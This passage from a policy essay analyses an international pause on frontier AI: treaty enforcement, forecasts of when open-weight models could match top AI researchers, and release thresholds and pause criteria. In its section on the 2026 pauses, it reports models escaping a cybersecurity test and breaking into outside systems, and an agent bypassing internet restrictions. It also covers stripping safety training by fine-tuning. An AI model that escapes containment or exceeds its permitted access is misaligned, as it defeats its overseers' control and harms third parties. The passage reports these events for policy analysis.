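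A pause would also be easier to enforce because frontier development depends on relatively few people. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview these researchers, keep track of where they work and help them find other jobs. Helping them find jobs has a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

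Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, plus asylum for informants and their families. Whistleblowing is most likely to expose projects with many staff, any of whom might object, and less likely to expose someone who works alone and has no colleagues to report them.

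A ban would also discourage research that inspectors never find. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. Suppose that algorithmic progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell in proportion. At 10 percent of the present effort, a tenfold yearly reduction in the compute needed would become:

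10^0.1 ≈ 1.26 times a year

The cluster limit would then lose as much of its value in about five years as it would otherwise lose in six months. This is probably optimistic, because a smaller group could concentrate on the most promising ideas. Scher also calls the estimate speculative.

The largest uncertainty is how much research AI systems will do. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. Tracking human experts would then reveal much less, and a secret project would need only chips and a capable enough model. If developers had already published such a model's weights, chips would be the only obstacle. Scher therefore includes measures to stop developers from building or spreading models that can automate AI research, though he concedes that current tests cannot prove that a model lacks this ability. He regards secret data centres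 as the hardest problem, since they could run such models and test their ideas.

### Acting on a discovery

Inspectors have to find a violation while there is still time to stop it. In Gan's model, that time shrinks as countries install more chips. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's governing council cap yearly chip production. If the violator is an open-weight developer, governments would also have to act before it publishes the weights.

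The treaty's rules for surprise inspections have a serious weakness, which is that the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the council had agreed unanimously, and the council would at first consist of those two countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected country no right to refuse, although no member has ever requested such an inspection. An AI treaty would probably need a similar rule for the two governments to trust it.

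Members would begin with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join. The text permits cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres as a last resort. Such threats might deter a small country that hosts an open-weight developer, but they are much less credible against a nuclear power, because carrying them out could start a far larger war.

### Privacy and legitimate computing

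At the largest data centres, these checks would mostly burden companies that already face audits. Smaller institutions would lose more. A university with 50 H100s would have to move them to a monitored facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues point out that many people already use rented chips remotely, but a laboratory with confidential medical data may have good reasons to keep its computers on site. The treaty allows exceptions for work such as medicine and self-driving cars, and lighter inspections for sensitive government sites. Its restrictions on chip research would be harder to limit to AI, because some of the same manufacturing advances also improve phones and other computers.

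The checks on research would intrude further into people's lives. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, review of their work before publication, lie detectors, and automated scanning of all prompts to AI models and all their responses. He notes that a government could use such powers for political repression or to suppress lawful research. Automated reviewers could limit the damage by reporting only suspected violations, but inspectors would need to be sure that nobody had deceived the reviewers.

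Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, but they think an unrestricted race is more dangerous because it could leave superintelligent AI under the control of perhaps one to ten people. This comparison will persuade only readers who expect such systems fairly soon. Kryś and colleagues add that decentralised training could reduce the power of large companies and let people contribute private data to a model without handing the data over. A ban on decentralised training methods would give up these benefits.

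How much a pause reduces privacy also depends on when it begins. With a limit of 16 H100s, hardware rules mostly affect companies and institutions. If governments waited until a few chips were enough to train a dangerous model, they would have to monitor private individuals to get the same protection.

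## When open models could reach transformative capability

If nobody pauses, an open-weight model could match the best human AI researchers between late 2027 and spring 2029. That estimate adds a lag of four to ten months to recent forecasts for the leading companies. If only the leading companies stopped, the date would move to between 2029 and 2033. If all large training runs stopped, it could fall anywhere from 2029 to the 2050s, depending mainly on whether governments also slowed research. These dates assume that the developer publishes the weights, and they rest on forecasts that many experts consider far too early.

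### Forecasts for the frontier

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed forecasts and uses three milestones. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI could automate all white-collar work. Only the last milestone comes close to transformative capability, but the group expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead to it quickly.

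In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80 percent interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

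Their simplest method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo assumed that programmers at leading companies were working twice as fast with AI, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up:

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings
4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

The starting value is uncertain. METR measured speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x in a study that it believes was biased downward, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April. By November, staff using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Starting from 12x in November, the same formula would predict an automated coder by about March 2027. The method's accuracy is therefore limited by how well people estimate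 their own productivity.

The forecasts changed again in November, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, which is what one gets by counting 80 percent of the extra speed:

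1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4 percent in even their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

Their methods still give dates more than a year apart. Adjusting their full model to fit the 1.7x estimate gives February 2027. Extending the recent pace of improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July 2027, or September once they allow for uncertainty in the inputs. Extending the trend in staff productivity gives mid-2028.

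The evidence behind the update is also hard to check. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reported that METR's figure of 1.9x ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty. Anthropic published the curve behind the 1.9x but removed much of the evidence about AI's contribution, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80 percent. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

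Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. As of July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute study, reports a median forecast of 2050 from experts surveyed in April and May, assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100. The study defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This milestone is much broader than automated AI research, and the panel answered before METR's report came out, but neither fact seems enough to explain a difference of more than twenty years. The two groups mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

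### Assumptions behind the dates

The table's milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, because the newest forecasts cover it and it might lead to transformative capability soon afterwards. The table leaves out the February 2027 estimate, which depends most directly on METR's guess about AI's contribution. Both pauses begin in December 2026.

| | A. Nobody pauses | B. Only the leading companies stop | C. All large training runs stop |
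|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier date without a pause | July 2027 to mid-2028 | July 2027 to mid-2028 | Not used |
| Time to match the leaders | Lag of 4 to 10 months | Catch-up time of 8 to 12 months | Not used |
| Speed of progress after that | Not used | A quarter of the leaders' speed, constant or rising | Not used |
| Largest training run | No limit | No limit for followers | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute needed with the methods of December 2026 | Not used | Not used | 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
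| Yearly fall in compute needed | Not used | Not used | 1.5x with restricted research, 10x without |
| Publication of weights | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |
| Open model reaches the milestone | November 2027 to April 2029 | April 2029 to December 2033 | 2042 to 2053 with restricted research, 2029 to 2031 without |

The assumptions matter more than the exact months. For scenario C in particular, nobody knows how much compute the milestone requires, and the range in the table is only an illustration.

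### If nobody pauses

Without a pause, the calculation is a simple addition. If the frontier reaches a milestone in mid-2028, a lag of four to ten months puts open models there between late 2028 and spring 2029. The same lag applied to other forecasts gives:

| Forecast | Milestone | Frontier | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Late 2028 to spring 2029 |
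| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | March to September 2028 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 | May to November 2029 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | May to November 2030 |
| AI Futures, November 2026, model fitted to METR's estimate | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 | June to December 2027 |
| AI Futures, November 2026, recent pace continued | Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | November 2027 to May 2028 |
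| AI Futures, November 2026, staff productivity | Superhuman AI researcher | Mid-2028 | Late 2028 to spring 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | February to August 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050 | 2050 or 2051 |

The estimated date when open models become transformative depends much more on the choice of frontier forecast, which changes it by more than twenty years, than on the choice of lag, which changes it by six months.

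Some of these dates are probably too early, because the lag starts at a closed model's public release, whereas AI Futures forecasts when a company first has the system. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released them by the time of METR's report. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if one counts such internal models. If a company kept its first superhuman AI researcher private for four months, the range in scenario A would become March 2028 to August 2029.

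Benchmarks also tend to overstate how well open models perform in real work. In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder assumes that open models lag by about four months on benchmarks but expects them to need another 6 to 12 months to catch up in real work. The title refers to models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos that would be small enough to run on ordinary laptops. On that forecast, about three years would pass between the first model at that level and one that most people could run at home.

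The lag could also grow if AI speeds up research mainly at the leading companies. METR's chart shows Anthropic's models gaining about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year since. Suppose that open models start 8 points behind, as in Epoch AI's measurements from spring 2026, and continue to gain 15 points a year while the leaders gain 29:

lag at the start: 8 / 29 × 12 ≈ 3 months
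gap after one year: 8 + 29 − 15 = 22 points
lag after one year: 22 / 29 × 12 ≈ 9 months

This illustration is rough because Anthropic's index may not use quite the same units as Epoch's, and because open developers would probably speed up too by learning from better closed models. But Anthropic is trying to prevent some of that learning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the company had withheld the causes of its acceleration partly to avoid giving others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

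Chinese developers face other difficulties. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a Tom's Hardware article from late November, estimated that the gap could widen to nine months if defences against distillation work. The US government had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies elsewhere in Asia, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases as a result. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, although a recent change to the index had put Chinese models at a disadvantage.

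Theft could bring transformative open models sooner. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Stolen weights would become open only if someone published them, but a stolen recipe could save a Chinese developer months of research.

### If only the leading companies stop

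Suppose the leading companies stop in December 2026 while Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others continue. Variants of Gan's model suggest that a well-funded follower would need about 8 to 12 months to reach the level where the leaders stopped, so an open model would get there between August and December 2027.

To go further, the followers would have to make discoveries that the leaders had not made first. The frontier forecasts give a rough measure of how much work would remain. A superhuman AI researcher by July 2027 is seven months away at the leaders' speed, and one by mid-2028 is eighteen months away. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the followers would work at a quarter of the leaders' speed:

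√(1/16) = 1/4
7 months × 4 = 28 months
18 months × 4 = 72 months

Adding the catch-up time gives dates from December 2029 to December 2033. This calculation assumes that the followers' speed stays constant. If their computing capacity doubled every ten months, as the installed base of Nvidia chips has, and their research sped up accordingly, the shortest catch-up time would fall from 28 months to about 20, and the longest from 72 months to about 36. The range would then be April 2029 to December 2030.

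A pause by the leading companies alone might therefore delay an open superhuman AI researcher by one to five years compared with scenario A. Most of the delay comes from the second stage, when the followers have nobody to copy, so an estimate that counted only the catch-up time would leave out most of it.

The figure of a quarter could be too high or too low. It compares whole countries, but a single Chinese company might have much less than a sixteenth of what a leading American company has. It also assumes that followers who had caught up would get as much help from their own models as the leaders were getting. A government that pooled its country's chips could move faster than any of the companies could alone.

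Qian doubts that China's other advantages would make up for a shortage of chips during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but the extra power doesn't help without chips to use it. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies also give researchers less computing power for their own ideas.

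Qian's argument about staff is weaker for a long pause than for a short one. Researchers go to American companies partly for abundant compute and the chance to work at the frontier. A company that had stopped training stronger models could offer neither in the same way, and some of its researchers might leave for a competitor that was still training. They would take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of unreleased models.

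### If all large training runs stop

In the third scenario, governments also stop the followers, and nobody can legally train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An open developer can reach the milestone only when better methods bring the compute it requires below the limit. With r again as the yearly reduction in compute and C as the FLOP that today's methods would need, the wait is:

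t = ln(C / 10²⁴) / ln(r)

The next table gives the year in which a permitted run would be large enough.

| Compute needed with the methods of December 2026 | r = 10 | r = 3 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2029 | 2032 | 2042 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2030 | 2034 | 2047 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2031 | 2036 | 2053 |

If research continued freely and progress matched Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, underestimating C by a factor of a hundred would add only two years to the wait. If restrictions held progress to 1.5x a year, the same error would add eleven years. In this example, limiting training runs but not research would therefore provide about three to five years, no more than the longer estimates for scenario B.

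People who evaded the limit could reach transformative capability sooner. A volunteer network as large as Folding@home at its peak could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the limit. That would bring the date forward by more than seven years if r were 1.5, but by only about 16 months if r were 10. Secret clusters of data-centre chips would have the same effect and probably be more efficient.

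The formula also assumes that a developer starts from nothing, although published models would still be available. A reader commenting on *It Is Untenable*, which criticises *AI 2027* for leaving out open models, worried that a single good paper might make it obvious how to turn a 200-billion-parameter model into a weak form of AGI. The reader cited DeepScaleR, a very small model that became competitive with frontier models in high-school mathematics after $4,500 of fine-tuning. Pre-training a 200-billion-parameter model on as much text as Llama 3.1 would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far above the limit. Fine-tuning an existing model of that size might stay below it, and hobbyists could probably do it without anyone noticing.

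DeepScaleR improved in one narrow subject where a computer can easily check the answers, so it is weak evidence that fine-tuning could produce a general researcher. But developers now use much more of their compute for post-training, the training that follows a model's initial pre-training. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67 percent to 7 percent. A pause that covered only new pre-training runs would not restrict most of this training, so scenario C also requires limits on further training of existing models.

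No measurement supports any particular value of C. Training at the scale of the largest existing models, with the methods used for them, did not produce a superhuman AI researcher, but we don't know whether producing one would take ten times more compute, a thousand times more, or better training with the same amount. METR is confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which is some reason to take the last possibility seriously.

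### Whether developers would publish such a model

All three scenarios assume that the first open-weight developer to reach the milestone publishes its model immediately. Developers have so far published their models partly because doing so attracts users they could not easily attract otherwise. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

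But popularity has not brought much money. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Anyone can host a published model and compete with its developer on price. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that good open models will turn AI into a cheap commodity and destroy closed companies' profits. A follower with small profits loses little if that happens, but it may have more to lose once it has caught up.

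Some developers are already trying to earn more from their models. In August, DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first rise in an open model's list price that Mozilla had recorded. According to Tom's Hardware, Alibaba has kept the weights of its large Qwen 4 model private and sells access to it. Companies in the United States have moved toward open weights. A major laboratory returned to them in summer 2026, when Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. Amazon can profit from renting out the machines that run Ergo even if the model is free, so it has a more durable reason to publish than a company that sells only AI.

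A superhuman AI researcher would be especially valuable to keep private. Its owner could use it to build better models, but publishing its weights would give every competitor with enough chips the same advantage.

If some developers keep their models private, the public has to wait for another one to arrive. Suppose that open-weight developers reach the milestone one after another, four months apart, and each has a 30 percent chance of publishing:

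average number who keep the model private first: 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3
average extra delay: 2.3 × 4 months ≈ 9 months

That is about as long as the whole lag. Developers would probably influence one another, which would lengthen the delay, and an open model might then never appear.

### The omission of open models from *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might become far more capable than people. They later clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explained that a detailed story is less likely to be true than a vague one but gives people specific claims to examine.

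*It Is Untenable* criticizes *AI 2027* for mentioning "open source" only once, as something activists talk about. In the scenario, by February 2028 a closed model called Safer-3 can plan the creation of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models trail by a year, anyone could download a model with the same ability by February 2029. *It Is Untenable* argues that a system that terrifies its own developers is still worth mentioning a year later, when people could run it without safeguards.

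Kokotajlo replied in the comments that his group had thought about this a little but had very limited space. He guessed that a minor laboratory might publish an equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 model in 2028, though he said this was not guaranteed because the risks would be obvious. By then, he argued, the leading companies and governments would have large numbers of superintelligent systems that could discover most terrorist groups and limit the damage from any weapon terrorists built. He concluded that a year's lag during an intelligence explosion would make open models irrelevant. He stressed that he was not confident and encouraged the critic to write an alternative scenario.

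The critic asked for evidence that a one-year lag means irrelevance. Kokotajlo answered that it follows from how fast AI improves in the scenario, and he cited the group's own research to support that speed. The speed is still in dispute. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. At that pace, they calculated, the jump from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of within 2027. By November 2026, however, the group estimated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for about April 2027.

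Kokotajlo's reply is plausible for scenario A if AI improves that quickly, because much stronger closed systems would exist by the time an open model became dangerous. It does not apply to a pause, because the leaders would have no superintelligent systems to protect anyone, and an open model that caught up would be as capable as the best closed one. Defenders would still have far more chips to run their models on, but they would have lost the capability advantage his argument depends on.

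## Thresholds for open release and criteria for pausing

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law that sets a capability level at which a developer must keep a model's weights private or stop training. Their laws mostly require developers to assess and report risks. Some companies' policies go further, but each company writes and interprets its own.

A release threshold is a level of capability or training compute above which a developer should not publish weights, or should do so only under certain conditions. A pause criterion is a finding that should stop further training or internal use. A model can cross a release threshold without meeting a pause criterion, because a company may be able to control a dangerous model in its own data centre and still have no safe way to publish it.

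### Legal thresholds

The main threshold in the EU's AI Act is training compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to European Commission guidelines that PPC Land (2025) reproduces. The Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use (Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles). Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, so the duty can begin before training does.

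The EU AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open licence from preparing the usual technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. The European Commission's *Article 53* shows that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of such models must take steps to ensure the models' safety and security, whether the models are open or closed. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, though EUbusiness notes that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

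Llama 3.1 405B is well above the threshold, while Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below it. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it crosses the threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens:

10²⁵ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³

Meta used nearly that much text in 2024, so Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold.

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a capable model, so a fixed compute threshold misses more such models every year. Gomes (2026) also points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and that removing the safety training takes far too little compute to qualify. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but that would not remove copies on other people's computers.

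California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law treats open and closed models alike and lets the developer decide whether to release a model.

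In August 2026, following an executive order in June, the White House showed companies a framework for testing advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said that the testing is voluntary, concerns cybersecurity and excludes open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities qualify, and that the order lets the government access a model in the 30 days before its release. Officials might review open models later if those models' abilities improve sharply. The White House did not intend to publish the framework, and companies may disagree with officials about what counts as state of the art.

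The framework therefore exempts open-weight models, which nobody could withdraw after a mistake. An open model can pose more risk than an equally capable closed one, because the closed model has safeguards and a company monitoring its use. This weakens one defence of the exemption, which is that open models are still months behind and so can do little that some closed model cannot.

### Company thresholds

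OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, calls for adequate safeguards before the release of a High model, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. A Critical model, which could open new routes, needs safeguards during development too. The closest of these rules to a pause criterion is in the April 2025 version, which called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

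OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), but still began to release it two days later, with restrictions on its hacking abilities.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for more dangerous models. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy therefore gives Anthropic a reason to continue if its lead shrinks, whatever its tests show about the model.

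Meta, which has published many open models, wrote one of the few policies that cover both when to withhold a model and when to stop developing it. Under the first version of its Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and would stop developing one that uniquely enabled such an attack. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, noted that Meta then published its most advanced open models without a public assessment against this framework. Mistral, a French open-weight developer, had published only a framework for moderating what users type in. They concluded that, without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

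Zhipu joined Meta, Mistral and others in signing voluntary commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Zhipu's delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work is consistent with that promise. But a delay is a weaker safeguard than a threshold unless the developer announces beforehand which result would stop publication.

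OpenAI ran the best-known tests for an open-weight release before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on competition problems that require breaking into a system. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level in both fields. The altered model might have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it did not advance the frontier much.

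These tests measured what a capable attacker could do with the weights, which is the right thing to measure when deciding whether to publish them, but they could use only the methods of 2025. Within three months, Moonshot's further training of Kimi K3 more than doubled the model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws. A worst-case test would need a wide safety margin to remain valid after improvements of that size.

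| Rule | Kind | Trigger | Who decides | What follows | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Release | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Law and European Commission | Notification and safety duties; open-source exemption lapses | The Commission can lift a designation, but nobody can recall copies |
| California's SB 53 | Release | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Developer, subject to state enforcement | Public reports and incident reports | Developers can correct reports, but nobody can recall copies |
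| White House framework | Release | State-of-the-art hacking ability in a closed US model | Company and government | Voluntary testing | Yes, the company can withdraw the model |
| OpenAI, High | Release | Easier existing routes to severe harm | OpenAI | Safeguards before release | Yes, if OpenAI only serves the model |
| OpenAI, Critical | Pause | New routes to severe harm | OpenAI | Safeguards during development, with a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Yes, work can resume |
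| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause | Inadequate safeguards, if Anthropic has a significant lead | Anthropic | A possible pause | Yes, work can resume |
| Meta, High | Release | Significant help towards a catastrophic attack | Meta | No release | Yes, Meta can publish later |
| Meta, Critical | Pause | Uniquely enabling such an attack | Meta | Development stops | Yes, work can resume |

### What triggered the pauses of 2026

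Most of the pauses in 2026 followed accidents during training or testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had escaped from a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. In August, the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment while it secured its research environments and extended monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's explanation that as models become more capable, the risks of "developing and testing them internally also grow".

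Anthropic had also admitted that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 31 August it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September, this time halting training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. An agent in a training run had bypassed internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites.

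Only one of these halts resulted from a judgment about capability. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Reuters reported that the company stopped any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. No company paused because a training run had exceeded a compute limit.

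An open-weight developer could have the same kind of accident, because it happens before anyone decides whether to publish. Moonshot also relies heavily on reinforcement learning. But a weaker model is less likely to escape, and Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code in the V8 browser tests described earlier. If open models trail closed ones in cyber capability by AISI's figure of four to seven months, they might match the public closed models of July 2026 between November 2026 and February 2027, and the unreleased ones later.

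It is less certain whether the accident would lead to a pause. The developer would have to notice it, and smaller companies may have less monitoring. American signatories of a voluntary accord with the White House have promised to improve their monitoring. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that they would hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 and have minimum internal controls by the end of January. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open models, but not the Chinese open developers.

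The triggers for pausing after release differ between closed and open-weight models. A company that keeps its model closed can learn from its logs that people are misusing it, then restrict or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn how people use the copies they download, and pausing its own work would not stop them from using those copies.

### The case for a stricter release threshold

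The argument for setting the release threshold below the pause criterion has three premises.

The first premise of the case for release thresholds is that publication is irreversible. Supporters of open weights accept this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of July 2026, concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Moonshot could not comply with such an order in the same way for its open-weight model Kimi K3.

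The second premise is that people can remove safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment that undid a model's safety training with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and an AISI finding that a few dozen examples can do it in minutes. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose. Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but people linked to the Chinese military allegedly used its models.

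Gomes replies that the $0.20 attack worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack is a reason to control such services, but it barely weakens the premise, because OpenAI can inspect the examples, refuse the job or close the account.

The third premise concerns what people discover later. Suppose that each month there is a 1 percent chance that somebody finds a way to use a particular model for a catastrophic attack. Over three years, the chance of such a discovery is:

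1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 30 percent

If someone found a new way to misuse a model, a closed developer could block it for all users after learning of it. An open developer could publish a corrected version, but attackers would keep the old one. The decision to publish a model therefore has to account for everything people might learn to do with it, whereas a closed developer can revise its decision to serve the model at the next review.

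These premises support caution because a developer can publish a wrongly withheld model six months later but cannot take back one it wrongly published. However, a wrongful pause also does lasting harm if competitors catch up in the meantime.

The argument is weaker for systems that can automate AI research. A company with 100,000 chips could use one to build stronger systems without publishing anything, and most people who downloaded it would have too little computing power to do the same. A pause criterion for this capability might therefore need to be at least as strict as the release threshold.

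### Replies from defenders of open weights

A release threshold needs a fixed limit on risk as well as a comparison with what is already available. The comparison matters because withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can already download an equally capable one or find the same help elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned partly in this way when it compared gpt-oss with other open models. This reasoning is sensible for a single release but less so as a general rule. If every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, open models can reach any level of danger in small steps.

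Supporters of open weights also argue that openness helps people protect themselves. The industry letter says that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, that more teams can find flaws in a model they can inspect, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports an example from Hugging Face's investigation of the attack against it. Safety guardrails blocked the company from using a commercial model, one of the best tools available, for the work, so it turned to Zhipu's open GLM-5.2.

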